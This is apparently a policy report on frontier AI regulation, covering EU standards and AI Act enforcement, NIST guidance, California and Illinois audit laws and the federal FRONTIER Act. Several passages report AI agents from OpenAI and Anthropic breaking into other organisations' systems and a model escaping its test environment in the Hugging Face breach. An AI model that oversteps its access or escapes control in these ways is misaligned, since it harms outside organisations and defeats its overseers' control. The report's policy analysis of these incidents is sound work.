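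Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to agree on how to apply the code consistently. Non-signatories have no equivalent forum. The taskforce may decide what unclear phrases such as "adequately qualified" evaluator mean in practice, without legislators or campaign groups taking part.

### How CEN and CENELEC write standards

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its counterpart for electrical engineering, CENELEC, are private associations of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. They write standards for products from toys to lifts. A European law typically sets a general requirement, for example that a toy must not injure a child, and a standard specifies how strong the seams must be.

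JTC 21 is the joint committee on AI of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Its experts draft a standard in working groups and then send it out for an Enquiry, in which the national standards bodies vote and anyone can comment through them. The experts deal with the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote. At each step the committee seeks consensus, meaning that no important party has a sustained objection.

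The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* covers high-risk systems, which are AI systems in regulated products such as medical devices or in sensitive uses such as hiring and border control. It does not cover frontier models. The AI Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and those standards would replace the code as the strongest proof of compliance. Until they exist, the code is the most detailed text that OpenAI or Google has to follow in Europe.

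### Why the standards came late

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act took effect, and wanted them by April 2025. Smith, a specialist who writes a newsletter on AI standards, blames the delay on the number and complexity of the documents, the standards bodies' limited resources, and the difficulty of reaching consensus in one of their larger committees.

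An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but it did not fully match the AI Act, so the committee wrote its own. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, calls the new standard "home-grown". ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, whereas the AI Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. A company can manage its own risks very well and still harm other people, for example by rejecting qualified job applicants.

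In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that allowed them to publish a draft standard without a formal vote if the Enquiry vote was positive. Comments from the Enquiry would then wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that small groups of experts who were already active would finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. Their concern was reasonable, because a standard might be published with a real flaw that a consumer group had found during the Enquiry.

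The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to make sure its AI systems meet the AI Act's requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a wider suite. The Commission listed the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was about three years and five months after the first request, slightly longer than the three years and three months the AI Act took from proposal to entry into force.

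### How the delay moved the high-risk duties

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed linking their start to the availability of standards or other support tools, according to a summary published by the Austrian Parliament. The proposal also set final deadlines, after which the duties would apply even without standards. Companies would have been less likely to have to comply before guidance was available. But they could not have known the exact date in advance, and companies that help write the standards would have had a reason to work slowly until the deadline.

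Parliament and the Council dropped the link and kept only the final deadlines. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

In its recitals, legislators blame late standards, late guidance and national governments that had not set up their enforcement authorities. The Commission was partly responsible, since it missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. There was also political pressure. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

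Late standards were therefore one of several causes, though probably a necessary one. The same companies wanted a pause on the rules for general-purpose models, but those rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, three weeks after the code came out. Opponents of the high-risk rules could say that companies had no way of knowing how to comply, but this was harder to argue for general-purpose models because they had a code.

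### The voluntary American route

The United States relies mostly on voluntary technical guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 after Congress told it to write one. The framework divides risk management into four functions. A company *governs* by assigning responsibility for AI risks, *maps* the setting where it will use a system, *measures* the risks, and *manages* them in order of priority. A July 2024 supplement applies the framework to generative AI.

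NIST finished its framework in about two years, with workshops and several rounds of public comment. It had an easier job than JTC 21 because its framework is voluntary and following it gives companies no legal presumption of conformity. NIST could therefore recommend measuring a risk without saying what measurement was good enough.

State legislatures have since given the framework some legal force. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, and a 2025 Texas law both offer a defence to certain companies that follow it. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. A plaintiff could also cite the framework as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

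NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness. The center got access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements, first with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Government scientists can learn a lot this way, and a company may share more with a partner than with an agency that might fine it. But the company can withdraw, and a new administration can change CAISI's purpose.

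### What the Commission can do, and has done

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had four main powers over developers of general-purpose models. It can request documents and information, evaluate a model itself if the answers aren't enough, and require a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on sale before August 2025.

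The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents developers in dealings with the office. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which was a Saturday. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had stayed away from informal talks with the office.

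After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, the requests became more pointed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests in October, and other outlets prematurely called them an investigation. On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters in Lisbon that such requests always come first and that investigations were possible later. She also said the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

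Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the act applies to these incidents at all, because some of the models were still being tested. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official gave the office's position that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. The policy is sensible, but it is a bold reading of the act's exemption for testing, which lasts until a developer places the model on the market. A developer whose model escapes has hardly done that. If the Commission fines anyone on this basis, the EU's courts will probably have to decide whether that reading is correct.

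Virkkunen, the official who enforces the AI Act, also said in Lisbon that the act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. The act's articles contain no such requirement. She was describing one of the most disputed provisions of the voluntary code as law. The Commission can fairly hold OpenAI and Anthropic to the code because they signed it, but it would have a harder time with Meta, which didn't.

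Enforcement also depends on staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office more to do, including supervising AI systems built into very large online platforms. Its recitals call on the Commission to provide enough permanent experts but don't provide the money to hire them.

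### Who should settle the details

Critics of the European approach object first to who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in January 2025 that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. Writing a standard takes years of meetings, and a large company can pay someone to attend them all. One complainant raised concerns about the committee's transparency and mix of experts with the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions.

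The EU pays some public interest groups to help write standards. ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But these groups can't vote on a standard, because only the national bodies can. Companies also need to take part because they know how the systems work, and a committee without them might write tests that nobody could run.

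A more basic objection is that many of the questions aren't technical. In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the draft AI Act would leave value-laden choices to standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. For example, software that ranks job applicants might wrongly reject 10% of qualified men and 14% of qualified women. Engineers can measure that gap and suggest ways to narrow it, but whether four percentage points is acceptable is a question about discrimination, which legislators and courts usually answer. If a standard sets a limit, the standards body answers it instead, and if the standard only requires the company to record the gap, the company does.

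NIST's framework has the same problem, even though it is voluntary. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Including those references and calling for their removal both reflected judgements about which harms matter.

There is still a strong case for keeping technical detail about frontier models out of statutes. A list of tests for biological weapons knowledge written into the AI Act in 2024 would be obsolete by now, and legislators took eight months to pass the Digital Omnibus even though they treated it as urgent. The 13 experts produced the code in about ten months. Harmonised standards have been much slower, so the advantage over legislation belongs more to small expert groups than to technical bodies in general, but small groups are easier to lobby.

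It would be better for legislators to decide how much risk is acceptable and for experts to work out how to measure it. Aviation regulators do something similar when they set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure and let engineers show that an aircraft meets it. Nobody can yet estimate with similar precision how likely a model is to help someone cause an epidemic. The AI Act therefore requires developers to reduce systemic risks but does not specify by how much, and the code lets each developer propose its own limit, which the AI Office can challenge.

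## Independent audits, from academic proposal to state law

When a developer sets its own risk limit, someone outside the company has to check that the developer stays within it. The EU gave this job to a small public office. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, argued in April 2025 that private bodies would do it better if the government licensed them and rewarded developers that signed up. California passed a law on such bodies in September 2026, after legislators had removed the reward. Illinois's legislature chose to make audits compulsory instead.

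### The private governance proposal

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) builds on a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They described "regulatory markets", in which companies choose among competing private regulators. In Ball's version, a legislature creates a commission that licenses several private bodies, and each body writes its own safety and security standards. A developer that opts in picks a body, which audits it annually and certifies it if it meets the standards. A certified developer gets a safe harbour, which protects it from tort suits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

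A developer loses the safe harbour if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The protection also does not cover the developer's own use of a model, for example if an internal model escapes its secure environment and harms outsiders. Hugging Face could therefore have sued OpenAI over the July 2026 breach even if OpenAI had been certified.

Private regulators that compete for customers might do so by being lenient. Under Ball's proposal, if a lax body overlooks a serious danger at one developer, the commission can revoke the body's licence, and every developer it certified loses its protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid a body with a bad reputation. Ball admits the remedy is blunt, and a commission might not dare to use it against a body that had certified most of the industry.

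He expects a single government regulator to attract lobbyists from well outside the AI industry. Lawyers, doctors and teachers might press it to slow down products that compete with them, or to require that a licensed human review a model's work. He also doubts that Congress would fund it properly, because the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips lacks money and modern computers despite bipartisan support. And he thinks developers would share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body than with an agency that could use it against them.

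Ball doesn't trust liability alone either. Judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first safety standards, in whatever order cases reached them. He reports that only about half the money awarded in tort cases goes to victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. His main argument is that AI is a platform, like electricity or the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. A developer of general intelligence could also foresee almost any misuse, because people use intelligence for everything.

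The comparison with telephones is imperfect because a phone company can't easily tell that a caller is lying, while a developer can train a model to refuse some requests and can watch how customers use it. It fits open models better, because the developer loses that control once someone downloads the model.

### How SB 813 lost its safe harbour

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that sponsored a similar California bill, SB 813. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep records. On 26 March, a few weeks before Ball's paper came out, he replaced the text with one about AI. That version appears in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB813 Latest Draft* (2025), and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026.

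| | Text of 26 March 2025 | Text signed on 9 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private bodies | Multistakeholder regulatory organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who designates them | Attorney general, who must designate at least one | Government Operations Agency |
| Their role | Certify developers and models under their own plans | Assess risks, with no power to certify |
| State control over their methods | Attorney general can reject a plan but not modify it | Agency sets criteria for designation, after consulting working groups |
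| Length of designation | Three years | No fixed term |
| Check on independence | The body audits itself every year | Agency considers conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the result |
| Whether developers must take part | No | No |
| Effect in a lawsuit | A defence to liability, except for intentional misconduct | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |
| Deadline for the state's criteria | None | 1 January 2028 |

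The bill's first version protected companies more than Ball's proposal did. It made certification an affirmative defence, so a defendant could defeat a claim by proving that its model was certified when the injury happened. Ball would have protected developers only against claims over misuse by others, and only if they hadn't been reckless. The bill's defence applied to any claim for injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional, and wasn't limited to developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software and sends out its fleet anyway. If one of the vehicles killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the developer liable.

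The committee also noted that Fathom considered itself one of a handful of organisations qualified to do the certifying. Consumer lawyers and children's advocates opposed the bill because of the liability shield. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it too, although their members stood to gain from the shield. The two groups objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and to the exclusion of industry from the private bodies.

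McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care unless the plaintiff produced evidence to the contrary. The presumption was still in the bill in May, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Ball had listed a presumption as an acceptable fallback but warned that some companies might then decline to join.

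Later versions shifted from liability to standards. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes a January version that would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. By June, the bill called for the commission to write two sets of standards, one for complying with state law and a stricter one for companies that wanted to go further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) mentions no protection from liability in its summary of that version. The Chamber objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final text omits both the commission and its standards.

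The signed act left out the safe harbour. It makes an audit done to a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This adds little to existing law. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025 that a company could already argue it met its duty of care by following a good standard. An audit could even hurt a company in court if it revealed a fault that the company then ignored.

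Ball's proposal depended on developers accepting scrutiny in exchange for protection. Without the protection, a developer's main reason to hire one of these bodies is to reassure customers. That may be enough for a company selling to banks or hospitals, but a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to be assessed.

### California's register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires anyone selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 to register first with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 safety framework would probably count, but testing whether a model can write attack code probably wouldn't, unless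 it was part of such a check.

Registered auditors may not audit their own work or have a financial interest that would impair their independence. They may not assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had a material role in what is being audited. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version only bars individuals from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a frontier developer soon afterwards therefore still has a reason to be lenient. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead.

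Auditors must explain in their reports what they did not examine and where they lacked access. But the act requires them to give the report only to the company, and gives neither the state nor the public a right to see the findings. The agency can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

The register regulates a market that California has barely created. As of July 2026, the state had never enacted a requirement for independent AI audits, according to the Assembly committee. Legislators had cut one from SB 53 and another from a law on companion chatbots. The register's cost could also be a problem. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If the final version cost $5 million a year and 20 auditors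 registered, annual fees would have to average $250,000 per auditor to cover it.

### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026 with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and by July Governor Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill as largely mirroring SB 53 but adding a yearly audit by an independent third party. The audits apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and are due to begin in 2028.

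The auditor determines whether the developer has substantially complied with SB 315, which includes publishing a safety framework and following it. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation, the reasons for it and, where appropriate, how to improve. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. The auditor must disclose its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

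The state attorney general and the Illinois emergency management agency can read the full report, and the developer publishes a high-level summary for the public. The audits would help enforcement more than the California register does, because an outsider would look for breaches of the framework every year and have to put them in writing.

### What an auditor has to know and see

An auditor of a frontier developer needs several kinds of expertise. Suppose a company commits in its framework not to release a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place. A biologist has to judge the model's answers, and a machine learning engineer has to check that the testers tried hard enough to draw them out. A security specialist has to try to break the safeguards. Someone with audit experience has to confirm that the company tested the model it released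 and not an earlier version. A large accounting firm would be good at that last task but have to hire or borrow people for the others.

Auditors need access as much as expertise. Illinois's SB 315 gives them all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, which leaves room for argument. A June 2026 policy proposal from Anthropic is more specific. It would give evaluators an unredacted copy of the developer's latest risk report, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. Evaluators could publish criticism as long as they protected confidential information. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had accepted a much narrower remit.

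Giving more outsiders access to an unreleased model makes it easier to steal, because each of them is another way for a thief to reach it. Auditors can reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises and computers, but they then depend on the company to show them everything.

### Following a framework and judging it

Checking that a company follows its own framework is much easier than judging whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a company promises to delay any model that scores above 60% on a test of biological weapons knowledge, then releases a new model that scores 55%. An auditor can confirm the score from the records and report that the company complied. This compliance check doesn't establish whether 60% is a sensible limit, or whether the test measures what a real attacker would need.

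A case from product certification shows what can go wrong when an auditor asks only the first kind of question. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone until 2010, while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, regularly approved its quality system. The company knew about the certifier's visits in advance and hid the industrial gel before each one. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices, although they had to act on evidence that something was wrong.

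Illinois's audit mostly checks whether the developer complied. Its review of internal controls goes somewhat further, but a well-run company that follows a weak framework could still receive a favourable audit. California's independent verification organisations must show expertise in assessing the risk itself, so they would be better placed to judge whether a framework is adequate, but no developer has to hire one. A federal discussion draft of June 2026 would require auditors to assess both compliance and adequacy.

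A reasonable argument for starting with compliance is that a private firm with the power to fail a developer for accepting too much risk would be making public policy without answering to voters. An auditor can avoid this by publishing its opinion of the framework and leaving the decision to a regulator. Anthropic's proposal takes roughly this approach, with evaluators saying whether they agree with the developer's risk assessment.

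### Who pays the auditor

The Senate Judiciary Committee warned that private certifiers competing for business would have an incentive to lower their standards. The record in finance supports this. Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron in 2000 than from auditing it, and approved accounts that hid large debts. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and by creating a public board to inspect auditors. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that credit ratings became more generous and less informative when a third large agency took market share from the two incumbents. This is a problem for Ball's proposal, which relies on competition to keep private regulators efficient. However, under his proposal the regulators' customers could lose their legal protection, a threat the rating agencies'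 customers did not face.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have their pollution audited, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative by dividing 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit, and the plants in their group also cut their pollution.

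California's acts adopt only a small part of this remedy. SB 813 bars payment that depends on the result, and AB 1405 restricts conflicts of interest, but under both the company still chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to please the company to keep its business. A state could collect the fees and assign the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, but neither act provides it.

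### Whether there are enough auditors and standards

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". That is a serious objection to auditing every company that uses AI to screen job applicants, but a weaker one to auditing frontier developers, because there are so few of them. If SB 315 covers roughly the same companies as SB 53, Illinois will need about five audits a year. New auditing firms also have little reason to hire specialists until a law gives them customers, so the industry could remain undeveloped indefinitely if lawmakers wait for it to mature before requiring audits.

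The trade groups also say auditors have no settled standard to apply. Illinois tells them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have developed such standards for company accounts over many decades, but those standards don't cover how many attempts to break a model's safeguards are enough. AB 1405 requires auditors to use widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". TechNet would rather rely on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, but Europe's experience suggests they could take years to produce standards.

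A compliance audit can begin without a common standard because auditors can check a developer against its own framework. Two auditors may still reach different conclusions about the same company if its promises are vague. A pass at one developer is also hard to compare with a pass at another. Publishing the auditors' methods would at least let outsiders see why their conclusions differed. SB 813's designated bodies must send the state and the legislature yearly summaries of their methods, but the law does not require them to report their findings on any company.

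## The FRONTIER Act and the dispute over state laws

California, New York and Illinois can set rules for frontier developers only as long as Congress lets them. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would create federal duties for these developers and stop states from imposing most of their own. By November Trahan wanted stricter state laws to survive, and Obernolte had not agreed.

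### How federal law displaces state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. In express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it overrides. Conflict preemption applies even without such a clause, when nobody could obey both laws at once or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

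A federal law can be a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, because states may require higher pay. Federal rules on nutrition labels are mostly a ceiling, because states can't require a different label for the same food. If a federal law gave AI developers 72 hours to report an incident and a state required a report within 24, the state could enforce its deadline if the federal law were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. If Congress had said nothing about state laws, the state could probably still enforce its deadline, because a developer that reports within 24 hours obeys both laws.

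A president cannot preempt state law just by signing an executive order. The president uses an order to direct federal agencies, and the authority to do so must come from the Constitution or a statute. An agency's rule can preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject.

### The moratorium and Executive Order 14365

Supporters of preemption first asked Congress to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on these laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

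President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge states' AI laws. States whose laws the administration found "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The president does lack that authority, which is why the order relies on lawsuits and withholding money.

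The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further on 1 July 2026, when it voted to seek comments on a proposed statement about state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Under the statement, the FTC would consider such a law "impliedly preempted" wherever it clashed with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. The statement would be weak support in court because it would only give the agency's interpretation of the law, to which judges no longer defer.

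By late November neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling. Political pressure may have achieved more. In May, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law based mainly on notices, though the act had faced strong opposition within the state since 2024. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill much like SB 53. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then unseated a sitting state senator in a primary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

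### Free speech and interstate commerce

Executive Order 14365 also raised two constitutional arguments against state AI laws. One relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, which bars states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or burdening interstate trade far more than a law's local benefits justify.

The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in 2023. It upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of those pigs. SB 53 treats developers from every state alike, and most of the companies it covers are in California. New York's law, like the pork law, falls mainly on businesses based elsewhere.

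The other argument is that disclosure laws violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. A government can usually require a business to disclose plain facts about its product, but it has much less freedom to make the business express an opinion. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California held that the state probably couldn't make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. A frontier developer could argue that it is also expressing an opinion when it publishes its view of how likely its model is to help someone build a weapon. California could reply that SB 53 mainly requires facts about testing and safeguards, and lets each company choose its own thresholds.

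xAI has used the free speech argument against AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend that law while the case continued. The ruling was preliminary, and SB 53 asks developers for more judgement than AB 2013 does, so it is only a rough guide to how SB 53 would fare. The First Amendment also binds Congress, so a ruling against California's disclosure rules would threaten any federal rules modelled on them.

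### What the FRONTIER Act requires

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preempting state laws, according to LawAI. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to join him. On 4 June 2026 they published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which covered jobs, research and cybersecurity as well as frontier models. The provisions on frontier models became a separate bill, H.R. 9925, which was introduced and referred to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

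The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers listed above it in this table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
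| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; report risks from internal use; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its precautions are adequate, at least every six months |

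In some ways the bill is stricter than the state laws. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have qualified. OpenAI had announced its role in the breach two days before the bill was introduced. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

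The bill also sets something close to a safety standard, because a verifier has to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. But the penalties in that part of the bill are for failing to hire the verifier, give it access or respond to its findings. A very large developer that responded to the findings but rejected the verifier's advice would not owe a fine for that alone.

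Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could sue to collect them. The Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Raising it would help if hundreds of harmless models crossed 10^26 operations, but not if better algorithms made it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer. The bill's cross-references also need fixing, because it numbers its definitions but refers to them by letter, so "subsection (l)" apparently means paragraph 12.

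### What states could no longer do

Section 9(b) bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at state laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

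The word "new" could cause a dispute. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new, because they have applied since January 2026. Developers would answer that a ban on enforcing state laws must cover some that already exist, and that the sponsors' summary names SB 53. The developers would probably win, but a summary is not part of the statute, and the drafters could avoid the dispute by deleting "new".

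Section 9(c) preserves state laws that don't single out AI developers, as well as rules on people who use or deploy AI, protections for minors, and rules for a state's own purchases. California could therefore continue its lawsuit against OpenAI, because the suit relies on general laws. SB 53's whistleblower rules would probably survive too, because section 9(b) does not cover whistleblowing. The bill contains no federal replacement for them, since the sponsors left out the June draft's whistleblower protections.

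Section 9(b) would also leave some companies without any reporting duty. Its limit on state reporting laws covers incidents involving any AI model, but the federal duty covers only frontier models. So a state could not require the developer of a smaller model to report that the model had escaped its controls, unless a general law or one protecting minors already did so.

The bill also has a timing problem. Section 9(b) would apply on the day the act became law, but developers would have up to a year to publish their safety frameworks and get their first audits. If Trump signed the act on 1 March 2027, California would immediately lose the power to enforce its framework rules, and the federal ones might not apply until March 2028. The Commerce Department would have until 28 August 2027 to set up a way to receive incident reports. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification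 & Evaluation Research Institute, an auditing research group, praised the bill but asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements are ready.

### The severability objection

A more serious problem would arise if a court struck down the federal duties but left section 9(b) in force. Suppose a developer convinces a court that the act's disclosure rules violate the First Amendment. The court then has to decide whether the rest of the act can stand without them, a question lawyers call severability. Judges usually presume that it can, even if the statute doesn't say so. States would still be unable to require disclosure, and no federal rule would require it either. The June draft's limit on state laws would have expired after three years, but section 9(b) has no end date.

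The bill needs a clause, which could be a single sentence, that ends its limit on state laws if a court strikes down the corresponding federal duty. Critics complain that the bill has no severability clause, but the usual kind would make the limit more likely to survive without the duty, because its purpose is to save as much of a law as possible.

States would have some arguments without that sentence. They could say that Congress would never have displaced their laws if it had known that nothing would replace them. They could also cite a 2018 Supreme Court ruling that struck down a federal law telling states not to legalise sports betting. The Court held that Congress can regulate private companies but can't give orders to state legislatures. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because the same ruling approved of a 1978 law that stops states from regulating air fares, since that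 law gives airlines a right to set their own. A court could read section 9(b) as giving AI developers a similar right.

### Trahan's November outline

Well before the bill appeared, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. When the June draft came out, the group's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for regulation into a ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's three-year freeze on state laws.

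Section 9(b) already partly met these objections because it was narrower than the June draft, which would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. That included AB 2013, which is mostly about copyright and openness and would probably survive section 9(b). On 19 November Trahan published an outline that went much further. It replaced section 9(b) with "floor preemption", which would displace only state laws that protect the public less than the federal act does. The new version would also require more incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan has not released the full text.

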